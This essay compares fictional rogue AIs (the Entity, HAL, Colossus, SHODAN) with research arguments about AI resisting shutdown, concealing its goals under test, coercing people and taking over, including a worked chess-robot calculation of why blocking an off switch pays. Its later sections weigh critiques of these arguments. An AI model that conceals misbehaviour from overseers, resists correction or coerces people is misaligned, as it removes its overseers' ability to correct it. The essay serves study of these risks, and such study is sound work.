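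Frame Rated calls this an early example of what later became a cliché and mentions two *Scooby-Doo* episodes, from 2003 and 2006, with the same idea. A story set in an automated house does not need a spaceship or an underground civilization, and the victim may have paid for the installation. But a house is much easier to escape than either, so the writer has to explain why no neighbour or police officer breaks in. In *Demon Seed*, the computer imitates Susan so that the house seems normal from outside.

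### The Entity and its followers

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a machine called the Entity attacks people mainly by falsifying what they see and hear. It begins as a cyber weapon, which its operators plan to test by sabotaging the *Sevastopol*, a new Russian submarine. Instead, it develops a will of its own and tricks the crew into torpedoing their own vessel. Everyone aboard dies, and the Entity disappears into the world's computer networks. The head of the CIA later explains that it can control defence, intelligence and financial networks worldwide.

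The Entity cannot physically touch Ethan Hunt, the agent trying to destroy it. In Venice it breaks into his team's communications, imitates his colleague Benji's voice, and sends Hunt into a fight while another enemy kills his friend Ilsa. The trick works because the team relies on a radio link to know who is speaking. In the usual sequence, people first entrust a system to the machine, but no character decides to trust the Entity with this link. People delegate communication to networks, which the Entity enters without permission.

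*The Final Reckoning* (2025) adds nuclear arsenals. The Entity takes over the control systems of one nuclear power after another, and Hunt has three days before it captures the rest. The plot depends on one intruder being able to break into every government's weapons, although these governments are rivals and are unlikely to share control systems. The Entity's makers also cannot recall it. Its original source code is in a locked chamber aboard the wrecked submarine, and whoever recovers the code can destroy the Entity or control it. Several governments want control, and so does Gabriel, the Entity's former agent. Because they want control, they do not work together to retrieve the code and destroy the Entity, which might have worked.

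People don't depend on the Entity for food or air, so they could live without it indefinitely. The three days are how long they have until it launches the missiles. The Entity has to survive the war it intends to start, so it demands access to a secure digital bunker in South Africa. Hunt's team uses this need to trap it.

The Entity is a program spread across networks, so it also needs people to carry out physical tasks. HAL doesn't need followers because it controls the doors and pods itself. Gabriel steals and kills for the Entity in the first film, and members of a doomsday cult do so in the second. One of them, a Navy diver, tries to murder Hunt aboard an American submarine. Another attacks the president's command centre. The attack fails but gives the Entity time to take over the last of the world's nuclear weapons. The cult therefore has a practical role that the worshippers in Forster's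 story lack.

### From sealed rooms to networks

HAL controls only its own ship. By the 1970s, some writers were imagining programs that could move between computers. John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) is an early fictional account of a program that spreads this way. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student hacker creates a program that takes over other people's machines to survive and find him. The film version of *Demon Seed* (1977) falls between the confined machine and the program that spreads, because Proteus escapes through a single line and then builds another closed room at the other end. SHODAN starts on a sealed station and spends the last part of the game trying to copy itself into Earth's network. The Entity leaves its submarine in the opening sequence.

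Forster's Machine, from 1909, already spans the globe with wires under the seas, while each of its users sits alone in a sealed room. Older machines could also deceive, as HAL's false reports of a failing antenna show. Later fiction changed the balance between physical control and deception. HAL lies for a while and then kills with the ship's equipment, whereas the Entity lies almost all the time. Its victims can travel wherever they like, but they can't find a screen or voice they can trust.

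Networks make the machine harder to defeat, but they also leave the hero no physical place to confront it. Bowman can float into a room and take HAL apart, and the hacker can shoot SHODAN's cameras. The *Mission: Impossible* films solve this problem by tying the Entity to physical objects. Hunt has to find a key in two pieces, a module in a wreck and a drive that can hold the whole program. At the end, his colleague Grace hands him the drive in Trafalgar Square.

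His team also keeps relying on equipment and people outside the network. The hacker Luther Stickell works in an off-grid laboratory under London, an exiled CIA analyst has memorized the submarine's position, and two characters escape by dog sled. Most of these details make for good action scenes, but they also imply that the Entity's power has gaps, because even a machine that controls every database can't control what an analyst remembers.

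### Useful to the story, and missing from it

A computer program has no body, so films give it doors, pods or a mechanical arm that the audience can watch it use. In *2001*, these turn a disagreement about an antenna into a fight for air, and the warning displays over the sleeping crew let Kubrick show three murders without an actor playing the killer. When the shutters close in *Demon Seed*, the viewer immediately understands that Susan is trapped. Films about AI that acts through networks have more trouble showing what the machine does, which may be why the Entity in the *Mission: Impossible* films gets Gabriel, a human villain whom Hunt can chase across a train and between two biplanes.

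Control of a vital system also sets a time limit. The air will run out or the missiles will launch, so the characters have to act before they understand the machine. A closed setting keeps the cast small and prevents them from leaving. Forster's society, by contrast, has years to repair the Machine, and the suspense comes from watching people fail to do so until only a few hours remain.

Stories with this arrangement usually leave out maintenance crews. Nobody aboard *Discovery One* has the job of looking after HAL, and HAL never explains who will repair the ship once everyone is dead, though it might manage with the pods. Proteus has even less use for a crew, since it can build whatever it needs in Harris's basement. Forster makes maintenance central, and *System Shock* includes technicians whom SHODAN has to stop. This makes both stories more believable about infrastructure, although Forster's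 machine has no mind and SHODAN has one of the most theatrical in the genre.

Separate systems are rarer still. Writers who want a single villain tend to connect everything to it, so the computer that navigates a spaceship also controls life support for the hibernating crew. If the hibernation units had run on their own circuits, HAL could still have killed Poole and locked Bowman out, but three more people would have been alive to oppose it. If the *Sevastopol*'s crew had had a second source of information that the Entity could not alter, they might not have fired. In *The Final Reckoning*, even one isolated arsenal would have kept the Entity from gaining complete control, though it would not have prevented a terrible war.

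When a story does include a backup, it often adds suspense but little safety. In the finished film of *2001*, Mission Control runs a second computer of HAL's type, which correctly finds that HAL is wrong about the antenna. But that computer is on Earth and has no control over the ship, so the astronauts know that something is wrong and still have to deal with HAL themselves.

In these stories, manual operation tends to survive only where the hero needs it. Bowman has an emergency airlock, Kuno has a forgotten shaft for workmen, and Hunt connects two pieces of hardware by hand while falling through the air. A ship with hand-operated controls in every compartment would be safer, and HAL could do far less on it. These plots show convincingly how people might suffer if nearly every safeguard failed together, but they contain no evidence about how often that would happen, because the writer decides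 which safeguards exist. In the clearest case, Forster's society finds its respirators slightly vulgar and gives them up for no technical reason.

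## The ultimatum and how it ends

A machine that controls air or missiles can hurt people, but to make them do something in particular, it has to tell them what it wants and what will happen if they refuse. The fullest example is in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Joseph Sargent's film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). Unlike SHODAN, which never offers Earth any terms, Colossus announces its terms to the whole world on television.

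### An order to prevent war

Colossus is a computer under the Rocky Mountains whose job is to prevent war. In the novel, Charles Forbin designs it to respond automatically to a nuclear attack on the United States of North America. The President gives it permanent control of the country's nuclear weapons because he expects that an unemotional machine nobody can interfere with will be safer than human commanders. In its January 1967 review, Kirkus Reviews quotes the claim that "no human being can touch Colossus" once it is running. Forbin has misgivings. When a colleague proposes banning *Frankenstein* for scientists, he replies that everyone else should have to read it (Dellinger 2019, *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*).

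The designers left out an off switch on purpose. USC ICT's *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), a humorous column by the AI researcher David Pynadath, explains that they wanted to keep people out, presumably Soviet agents. A saboteur might be able to reach any switch that the President could. Automatic retaliation also deters attackers, who can't hope that the President will lose his nerve. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, an essay from a blog about technology in films, nevertheless finds the missing switch the one unbelievable part of the premise. Fear of sabotage explains why a government would want a machine that is hard to stop, but not why nobody objects to one that is impossible to stop.

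Soon after Forbin switches it on, Colossus detects Guardian, a Soviet computer with the same job, and asks for a connection. Both governments agree. The computers start with multiplication tables, reach calculus in less than an hour, and then develop a language that no human can follow. In the film, Forbin tells the President that the computers' exchange has already produced a new statement about gravitation. The American and Soviet leaders worry that the machines are also sharing military secrets, so they cut the line.

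Colossus looks for another route to Guardian, then threatens to fire a missile at a Soviet oil field unless the humans restore the connection. The scientists think it is bluffing, but both computers launch missiles. In the film, the connection comes back in time for Colossus to shoot down the missile heading for Texas, but its own missile destroys the oil complex and a nearby town. In the novel, the computers intercept both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. In the film's cover stories, the Soviet leader blames a meteorite and the President says that a missile went off course during a drill, according to Jovial Jay's review, *Colossus*.

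### Sabotage and punishment

Forbin consults Guardian's Soviet designer, called Kupri in the novel and Kuprin in the film. In the novel, they plan to disable both countries' warheads slowly, during routine maintenance. The computers order the designer's execution, and Colossus has cameras and microphones installed so it can watch Forbin day and night.

Forbin gets some privacy by telling Colossus that he needs regular sex. It asks how many nights a week he requires, and when he answers "every night," it points out that it asked what he requires, not what he wants. They settle on four. His colleague Cleo Markham poses as his mistress and carries messages to the rest of the team.

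In the film, the team feeds Colossus a program meant to overload it, and technicians fit dummy arming modules to the missiles while servicing them. Colossus discovers the overload attempt and has military police shoot two scientists. It lets the others believe the dummy modules are working. Then, according to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, it blows up missile sites in both countries. The punishment is far larger in the novel, where Colossus detonates a warhead the saboteurs have tampered with and destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile.

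In the film's broadcast, Colossus calls itself "the voice of World Control" and tells its audience, "Obey me and live or disobey me and die." It says that it has killed thousands to prevent the deaths of millions, and promises to end war, famine, overpopulation and disease. It claims that people will lose only their pride, and that being ruled by a machine is less humiliating than being ruled by other humans. By now it has merged with Guardian, the Soviet machine. USC's *Colossus*, a commentary on the film, says instead that Colossus destroys Guardian, but this does not fit the announcement that the two are one.

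### Threats that make people act

The economist Thomas Schelling published *Arms and Influence*, a study of military threats, in the same year as Jones's novel. Schelling distinguishes taking something by brute force from coercion, which uses the fear of harm to make someone hand it over. He divides coercion into deterrence, which is meant to stop people from doing something, and compellence, which is meant to make them do something. The person making a deterrent threat can set it up and wait, possibly forever, and it has worked if nothing happens. A compellent threat needs a deadline. Schelling warns that too short a deadline makes compliance impossible and too long a deadline makes it unnecessary. Complying is also more humiliating under compellence, because everyone can see the victim give way, whereas a person who was deterred can claim never to have intended the forbidden act.

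The American government builds Colossus to control the missiles that deter a Soviet attack. When Colossus demands its connection to Guardian, it uses those missiles to force the government to comply.

Schelling also argues that a threat has to contain a promise. If a gunman says that he will shoot anyone who takes another step, people stop only if they believe that stopping will save them. A simple rule shows how the threat and the promise work together. It is an illustration and does not come from Schelling's book. Suppose that people who refuse a demand suffer a harm D with probability q, and that people who comply suffer the same harm anyway with probability r. Complying also has its own cost, C, such as lost freedom. The expected loss from refusing is qD, and the expected loss from complying is C + rD. Complying therefore pays when

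C < (q − r)D

If D is 100, q is 0.9 and r is 0.1, refusing brings an expected loss of 90 and complying brings an expected loss of 10 plus C, so people should accept any demand for which C is below 80. If r rises to 0.9 and the threatened harm stays the same, that harm is equally likely whether people comply or refuse, so they have no reason to accept any demand for which C is above zero.

Colossus has to convince the scientists that q is high and r is low. Before the first launch, they think it is bluffing. If they put q at only 0.2, with r still at 0.1, they should not give up anything worth more than 10. Colossus convinces them that q is high by firing the missile, and when it shoots down the other missile after they reconnect the line, they have evidence that r is low. In the broadcast, it does both by reminding people of the dead and promising them plenty.

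The destruction of the oil complex makes the promise less credible. Sci-fi Interfaces points out that the Soviets say they were trying to reconnect Guardian and ran out of time. They were already complying, and Colossus let the missile hit them anyway. This is Schelling's problem of the short deadline, and anyone who learned what had happened would have reason to put r higher. Pynadath jokes that Colossus could have managed with one rule, "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." That rule doesn't tell X what will happen after it hands over Y.

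A pure tormentor cannot gain cooperation by threatening suffering. AM, for example, tortures its captives whether they behave or not, so for them r is about as high as q.

The rule covers one demand at a time, and Colossus makes a series of them. Suppose it makes three, and accepting each means a loss of 40. Each loss is below the limit of 80, so each demand looks worth accepting when it arrives, but the losses add up to 120. That is more than the expected loss of 90 from refusing at the start, assuming one refusal would have settled the matter. Early concessions can also strengthen later threats. For example, secret resistance is much more dangerous once Forbin's team has installed the cameras.

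The rule also treats everyone as if they feared the same thing equally. In the novel, Forbin asks Colossus to kill him after the destruction of Los Angeles. A threat to his life would be useless at that moment, and Colossus instead tells him that he will come to respect and even love it.

A threat that works may still be wrong. Sci-fi Interfaces takes Colossus's defence fairly seriously, comparing Colossus to an adult who grabs a toddler at the edge of a motorway, and estimates that war has killed between 150 million and 1 billion people in history. If Colossus ends war, its killings might prevent far more deaths. But the essay objects that Colossus never shows people why it is so certain, and that humanity got through the Cold War without such a dictator. The second objection is weaker than it looks, since surviving a danger once doesn't show that it was small. The first is more serious,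 because the film's audience mostly hears about Colossus's superior intelligence from Forbin, and the public in the story has even less evidence when Colossus promises to cure disease.

### What the machine still needs

A compellent threat benefits a machine only if people can give it something it cannot get more easily by itself. Colossus needs people for many tasks. In the film, it can launch missiles but cannot aim them, according to Sci-fi Interfaces. People also install its cameras, build it a loudspeaker and service its weapons. In the novel, it orders Forbin to build a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight and evicts the residents to make room. Colossus could not get this work from people it had killed, and people who expected to die anyway would have little reason to do it.

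This need gives people some power over the machine. The film's saboteurs can reach the warheads only because Colossus has demanded maintenance, and Forbin can bargain for privacy because Colossus wants him alive and working. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Apple," the machine Vaal depends on food from the villagers who worship it. Captain Kirk stops them from feeding it while his ship fires on it, and together these drain its power.

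A machine that needs people only to leave it alone can rely on deterrence, as the Eschaton does with its ban on time travel. A machine that nobody could harm, and that could mine, build and repair everything without human help, might look after people, ignore them or kill them, but it would have no reason to give them an ultimatum first. Colossus moves some way in this direction over the three novels. In the last one, construction equipment under its control completes a huge industrial project.

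### From obedience to worship

*The Fall of Colossus* (1974) begins five years later. The new computer on the Isle of Wight, also called Colossus, rules the world and has abolished war and poverty. Televised battles between replica battleships have replaced most sports. A growing movement called the Sect worships Colossus as a god and regards Forbin as an apostle, "Father Forbin." He despises the cult but has come to accept the computer's rule.

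Colossus does not demand worship in its first ultimatum. It predicts that people will come to accept it, and in the film it bases this prediction on self-interest, which it calls humanity's most enduring trait. Life under Colossus gives people much to be grateful for and much to fear. Hachette's description of *The Fall of Colossus* mentions constant surveillance, a ban on art, and a Sect that enforces the computer's word and hunts for traitors. The penalty for working against the machine is beheading.

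A religion changes two of the numbers in the rule above. Believers think obedience is right, so obeying is less of a burden to them, and C falls. They also watch their neighbours, which makes Colossus more likely to catch and punish those who resist, so q rises. Colossus can then rule without repeating its threats. It is hard to tell how many people sincerely believe, because a frightened person under constant surveillance has every reason to act devout, and Colossus has trouble understanding human feelings.

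It tries to learn about them through experiments, some very cruel. In one that Dellinger describes, Colossus tests whether an artist will give up his life to try to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. He would rather die than lose the painting, so a threat to kill him would not have made him give it up.

### Disconnection, argument and defeat

HAL loses because Bowman can reach its circuits and pull them out. Hackaday's *Computers of Fiction* (2024) similarly concludes from films about killer computers that such machines need "an off switch you can reach." Pynadath traces the difference between HAL and Colossus to their sponsors. HAL's space programme allowed for a faulty computer, while the military behind Colossus worried more about enemies than about its own machine.

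Physical access alone would not have saved Forbin's team. They can cut the line to Guardian and tamper with individual warheads, but each action leaves Colossus running with thousands of other missiles, and it detects what they did and retaliates. An off switch is useful against an armed computer only if it stops the computer and its weapons at the same moment, before the computer can respond. Somebody also has to decide who may use the switch and when, which Sci-fi Interfaces rightly calls a difficult problem. An official who could single-handedly switch off a country's defences would be an obvious target for the enemy.

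In *Star Trek*'s "The Return of the Archons" (1967), Captain Kirk ends the rule of the computer Landru by talking it into destroying itself. Landru appears as a robed man to its subjects, who belong to a placid community called the Body. Robed enforcers take outsiders and doubters away for "absorption," which forcibly alters their minds. Absorption is closer to brute force than to compellence, the use of threats to make someone act, because an absorbed person no longer has to weigh the consequences of obeying.

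A human leader, also named Landru, ended the planet's wars and programmed the machine to continue his work after his death. Its basic duty is the good of the Body. Kirk argues that people need freedom to create, that a society without creativity is dying, and that the machine is therefore harming the Body it exists to protect. The machine must also destroy whatever harms the Body, so once it accepts Kirk's conclusion, it has to destroy itself.

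Persuasion is a poor way to shut down a machine because it needs the machine's agreement. Kirk's argument works because Landru accepts his idea of what is good for people and is willing to apply the result to itself. Forbin has neither advantage with Colossus. It also has an order to end war, but its order is narrower, and by that measure it has succeeded. When people complain about their freedom, it replies that freedom is an illusion. Sci-fi Interfaces finds no evidence in the film that Colossus can question its goal at all. Colossus has a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot prevent war while it is off. Researchers have more general arguments for why a real system might resist.

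In Jones's *The Fall of Colossus*, people finally defeat Colossus by sabotaging it with a mathematical problem. Cleo, now Forbin's wife, and his colleague Ted Blake lead a secret resistance called the Fellowship, which receives help by radio from Mars. After Colossus imprisons Cleo, Forbin joins the plot and collects the problem from the Martians, and Blake feeds it into the computer. Colossus begins to make mistakes in its speech, tries to warn Forbin about a danger from space, and breaks down before it can finish.

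The shutdown creates two new problems. Blake immediately uses the automated battleships from the war games to threaten the world's capitals, so humans face another would-be ruler with some of Colossus's machinery. The Martians, the danger Colossus had been preparing for, come to Earth and demand half of its oxygen, which would kill about a quarter of the population.

In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), Blake's group restarts the original computer in the Rocky Mountains. Forbin dies destroying the Martians' oxygen collector with old battleships. Colossus then negotiates a slower transfer of oxygen that people can survive. According to Dellinger, it remains humanity's guardian until people learn enough to guard themselves. If people have depended on a machine for years, an off switch can work perfectly and still leave them in danger, because they have no other way of doing what the machine did.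 The plot doesn't prove that Colossus should have stayed on, though, because Jones invented the Martians who make its absence so dangerous.

The 1970 film has no such reversal, and the humans lose. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* contrasts the "neurotic" HAL with the emotionless, arrogant Colossus, and this difference helps to explain the ending. HAL makes a visible mistake about the antenna, which gives the astronauts a reason to disconnect it while they still can. Colossus shows no comparable fault before it disobeys, and by then it controls the missiles, so the last safe time to insist on an off switch was before Forbin turned it on.

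In the film, Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to love it, and Forbin answers "Never!" The novel ends on the same word with a question mark, and in the sequel Forbin is working for Colossus as Director of Staff.

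## How the stories compare with the argument for loss of control

Many AI researchers think that a machine with almost any goal, even a trivial one, would have the same reason as Colossus to resist being switched off. Much of the argument for worrying about loss of control depends on this point. The argument doesn't assume that the machine is godlike or malicious, but some philosophers and computer scientists think it gives far too little reason to predict a catastrophe.

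More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which counts control over AI as lost only if regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The report lists three conditions for this: the systems must have abilities that could defeat human control, they must tend to use those abilities harmfully, and people must deploy them in settings that give them the access and opportunity to do harm.

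### The argument in steps

The argument starts with goals. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a system, so they train it on a measurable stand-in, which may be flawed. Even when the stand-in is good, the system sometimes learns the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues give an example of each problem. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the usual place.

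Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct such a goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could have far more of this skill than any human and use it only to calculate the digits of pi. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not how likely they are.

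The next step is instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different goals would have the same reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described these tendencies as "drives" that advanced systems will have unless their designers counteract them. Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive. He adds other aims that would serve many goals, such as improving technology and protecting the goal itself from changes. Even a modest goal can use up a lot of resources, since an agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep using them to check its count if it had no other use for them.

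The last step is concealment. If people correct a system whenever they catch it pursuing the wrong goal, a system that can anticipate correction has a reason to behave well while they are watching. Bostrom warns that this good behavior lasts only as long as it serves the system's goal. For example, an agent that expected to calculate more digits of pi by destroying humanity than by cooperating would stop cooperating at once. Bengio and colleagues report that laboratory tests show early signs of the abilities this requires, with some models able to tell a test from real use.

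### A chess robot and its off switch

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more games, so by its own measure almost any action that keeps it from being turned off is worth taking.

Some invented figures make the reasoning clearer. Suppose that the robot's only measure of success is the number of games it wins, and that it wins six a day. Its operators plan to switch it off tonight, although it could run for another 80 days, which would bring 6 × 80 = 480 more wins. Blocking the switch would take half of today and cost three wins, and the attempt would succeed with probability s. The expected gain from trying is

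480s − 3

If s is 0.5, the robot gains 237 wins on average by trying. Trying is worthwhile even when s is very low, as long as it is above 1 in 160. The calculation includes no fear of death or love of power. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell making the same point about a robot servant: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead."

The result depends on the goal including the future, as Bostrom specifies in his version of the argument. If the robot counted only today's wins, the 480 would not count, and it would give up three games for no gain by blocking the switch.

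Designers could also penalize the robot for tampering with the switch. With s at 0.5, any penalty above 237 wins would make the robot leave the switch alone. But if 4,800 more wins were at stake, the penalty would have to exceed 2,397. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law might govern shutdown, describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of rewards can rule out disobeying a stop command in every case. The penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so designers would have to rank the stop command above every other objective.

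Russell's solution is to keep the machine uncertain about its objective. Suppose the robot treats winning as a guess about what its operators want, and takes their decision to switch it off as evidence that the guess is wrong. If it now thinks there is a 90 percent chance that each further win does harm equal to the good it had expected, continuing to run has an expected value of 0.1 × 480 − 0.9 × 480 = −384, so it does better by letting them switch it off. This works only if the robot trusts their judgement enough to put the chance of harm above 50 percent.

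*The Law of Stop* also describes a proposal by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer to make shutdown the system's main goal. A weak system could not reach that goal and would do the useful work people gave it instead, while one capable of defeating its containment would shut itself down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* identifies a way such a goal could go wrong. If training also rewards the steps that lead toward shutdown, the system may keep collecting those rewards and never shut down.

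### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

The chess robot has one goal, which the example assigns to it. A mathematical version of the argument, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, considers many possible goals at once. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that their models often represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself, and that agents tend to avoid such states because they close off every other option. For example, if an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being off, and the state it values most is chosen at random with equal odds, there is only a one in ten chance that it will value being off most.

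Developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, so a tendency across random goals may be weak evidence about the goals that training produces. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that even random goals would only bias an AI toward certain choices, not guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on instrumental convergence, concedes that a prediction requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

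The argument needs a further step to get from a robot that guards its off switch to one that rules the world. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Turner and colleagues suggest, without arguing for it at length, that an agent avoiding shutdown would then accumulate resources. The agent would disempower humans if it saw that as necessary for staying on, but the chess robot might need only an unguarded computer to hold a copy of itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that the argument needs substantial extra assumptions to support fears of a catastrophe.

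These objections seem right about what the argument proves. The argument gives developers a good reason to check whether capable systems resist correction, but it doesn't establish how often this will happen or how far a system will go. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about the danger. They concluded in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but this was before AI agents in a test at OpenAI broke into another company's servers that summer.

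### Losing control without a revolt

People might also lose control without any AI system resisting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through step-by-step delegation to AI, even if each system did what its users asked. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and distinguish it from the active kind, in which AI systems undermine human control.

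The argument begins with why institutions serve people. People influence them by voting and choosing what to buy, but governments and companies also need people to work, pay taxes, and staff the police and army. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. If AI systems did most work better and more cheaply, companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. Wages would shrink, so people would have less influence as customers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments funded mainly by oil.

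Kulveit and colleagues do not expect one institution to make up for the failures of another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend those profits on lobbying, and a state that supported the unemployed would gain power over them. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

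Forster's "The Machine Stops" is the closest story to this account, because nobody in it decides that the Machine should rule. But Forster's society dies when its equipment wears out, while the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe could keep growing by the usual measures after it stopped serving people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI systems stopped improving while companies still needed people for much of their work, those people would keep their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues rely heavily on historical comparisons and cannot show how fast the process would happen. They also admit that nobody has a plausible plan to stop it.

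### Six points of comparison

The comparison shows only which parts of the stories a reader could keep when thinking about the real risk. A story that matches the argument on some point is not evidence that the argument is true.

Most of the stories give a distorted picture of motive. AM hates its captives and SHODAN despises the hacker, but researchers mainly expect harm from indifference. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) compares this indifference to the way humans treat animals. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to exterminate it. Colossus is much closer to the argument than AM. It follows its order too well and kills thousands of people in the course of carrying it out. HAL also fits, at least in Clarke's novel, where it kills because it cannot reconcile two instructions. Human-like hatred is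 still possible. Bostrom allows that a machine copied from a human mind might inherit human motives. Language models, which learn from human writing, may fall somewhere between such a machine and one with no human motives.

Writers often make the machine dangerous at the moment it becomes conscious, as Herbert does in *Destination: Void* and Ellison does with AM. This is a distortion, because the chess robot's calculation gives the same result whether or not the robot experiences anything. Bengio and colleagues define deception and the other abilities on their list by what a system does, and state that they assume nothing about consciousness in these definitions. Whether an AI system could ever be conscious is undecided, but people could lose control of one either way.

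The stories also distort when a machine would announce itself. A machine that people could still switch off would gain from concealment, so speeches like SHODAN's would be a poor strategy. Colossus has better timing, because it hides its discovery of the sabotage until it is ready to punish the scientists. A machine that needs something from people has to tell them eventually, so a late ultimatum is compatible with the argument. A claim to be a god adds nothing to the ultimatum, except perhaps as a way of persuading people to obey.

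It is unclear how much a rogue AI would need people to obey it. Existing systems depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, so one that escaped control soon might have to persuade, pay or threaten them. The superintelligence Bostrom describes could build what it needed, and would treat people mainly as potential threats and raw material. In gradual disempowerment, the danger comes from institutions that no longer need people. A fictional machine god that depends on its worshippers is less alarming in this respect, because it has a reason to keep them alive.

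The speed of the takeover also varies in both fiction and research. Brown's computer takes power in seconds and Forster's Machine takes generations, while researchers' scenarios range from a sudden takeover to a long decline. Films usually show a sudden takeover, perhaps because they last only about two hours.

In most of the stories humans win, usually because one person reaches one vital object. This distorts how people might keep control. Bostrom notes that advanced software could make exact copies of itself, so destroying one machine might achieve little. In gradual disempowerment, there is no machine to destroy. Whether people would keep control is uncertain, but some evidence is in their favor. According to Bengio and colleagues, models that misbehaved in laboratory tests typically failed in basic ways or were detected by researchers. Good monitoring and early correction would be less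 dramatic than the endings of films, and would work best before a crisis.

### Films as evidence

Humans win in *System Shock* and lose in the 1970 film of *Colossus*, but neither outcome is evidence of the real odds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, explained why in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence." People who bring up *The Terminator* in a discussion of AI usually treat it more like a historical case than a prophecy, although an author invented its events and chose them for dramatic effect. Allowing for exaggeration does not solve the problem, because the discussion still starts from a scenario chosen without evidence.

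Details make a story more vivid but less probable. Suppose a story has four steps: an AI system escapes control, takes over people's air supply, demands obedience and calls itself a god. If each step has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole story is 1 in 16. The real probabilities are unknown, but adding a condition can only lower the chance of the whole story.

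Stories that support a researcher's view aren't evidence for it either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* begins its list of sources for the worry about shutdown with Clarke, 1968, the year *2001* came out. The citation is fair as history, since Clarke imagined the problem early, but HAL, the computer in *2001*, is not evidence that real AI systems will resist shutdown.

Some critics make the reverse error and reject a claim because it resembles a film. Eden found that opponents of the idea of superintelligence often attacked film plots instead of researchers' hypotheses, and sometimes attributed those plots to people who had explicitly rejected them. Resemblance to fiction is a poor test of truth, since H. G. Wells wrote about a Martian invasion but also about atomic bombs, which he described in *The World Set Free* in 1914, three decades before anyone built one. To refute the chess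 robot argument, a critic has to show that real systems do not pursue goals that way, or that designers can reliably prevent the result.

### The charge of disguised religion

Other critics compare the argument to scripture. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci, the historian of religions, examined popular books by technologists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. He found a pattern familiar from Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which people are not at home in the present world, a new world is coming, and they will enter it in purified bodies. In the technologists' version, they will enter it as minds running on computers. Eden lists several philosophers who regard the singularity, a predicted break in history when machines far surpass human intelligence, as a religious idea. Eden also mentions the mocking phrase "rapture of the nerds," which Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross, the creator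 of the Eschaton, used as the title of a novel.

The comparison fits Geraci's subjects well, many of whom were promising salvation, but it fits less clearly with people who are asking whether a machine will allow someone to switch it off. Similarity in form also doesn't show whether a prediction is true. Warnings about nuclear war, for example, describe the end of the world, and they concern weapons that exist.

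The charge is more serious when an argument assumes that a machine has unlimited ability. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro said that a system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve and that there were a million ways around constraints. He did not show that any particular system could find one. That leaves the machine's ability almost as unexplained as the lightning in Brown's "Answer."

Bengio and colleagues avoid this by dividing the necessary ability into parts, including long-term planning, evading oversight and making working copies of a system on other computers. Researchers can test for each part, and systems have failed several of the tests. This makes the prediction easier to challenge than a prophecy, although the evidence still cannot show what much more capable systems would do.

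### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the picture of AI as a superhuman agent in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades, because organizations had to learn how to use them. They also distinguish a system's capabilities from the power people give it. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail at small tasks first, and few people would then trust it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limited access to remain useful. On this view, ordinary caution should prevent the error the President makes in *Colossus* when he gives a new machine permanent control of the missiles.

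The main reply is that a good record on those small tasks may show only that a system behaves well under test, if it can tell when it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, which is reasonable as long as developers can detect it. Kulveit and colleagues would add that caution costs money, and that companies and armies may cut back on it to keep up with rivals.

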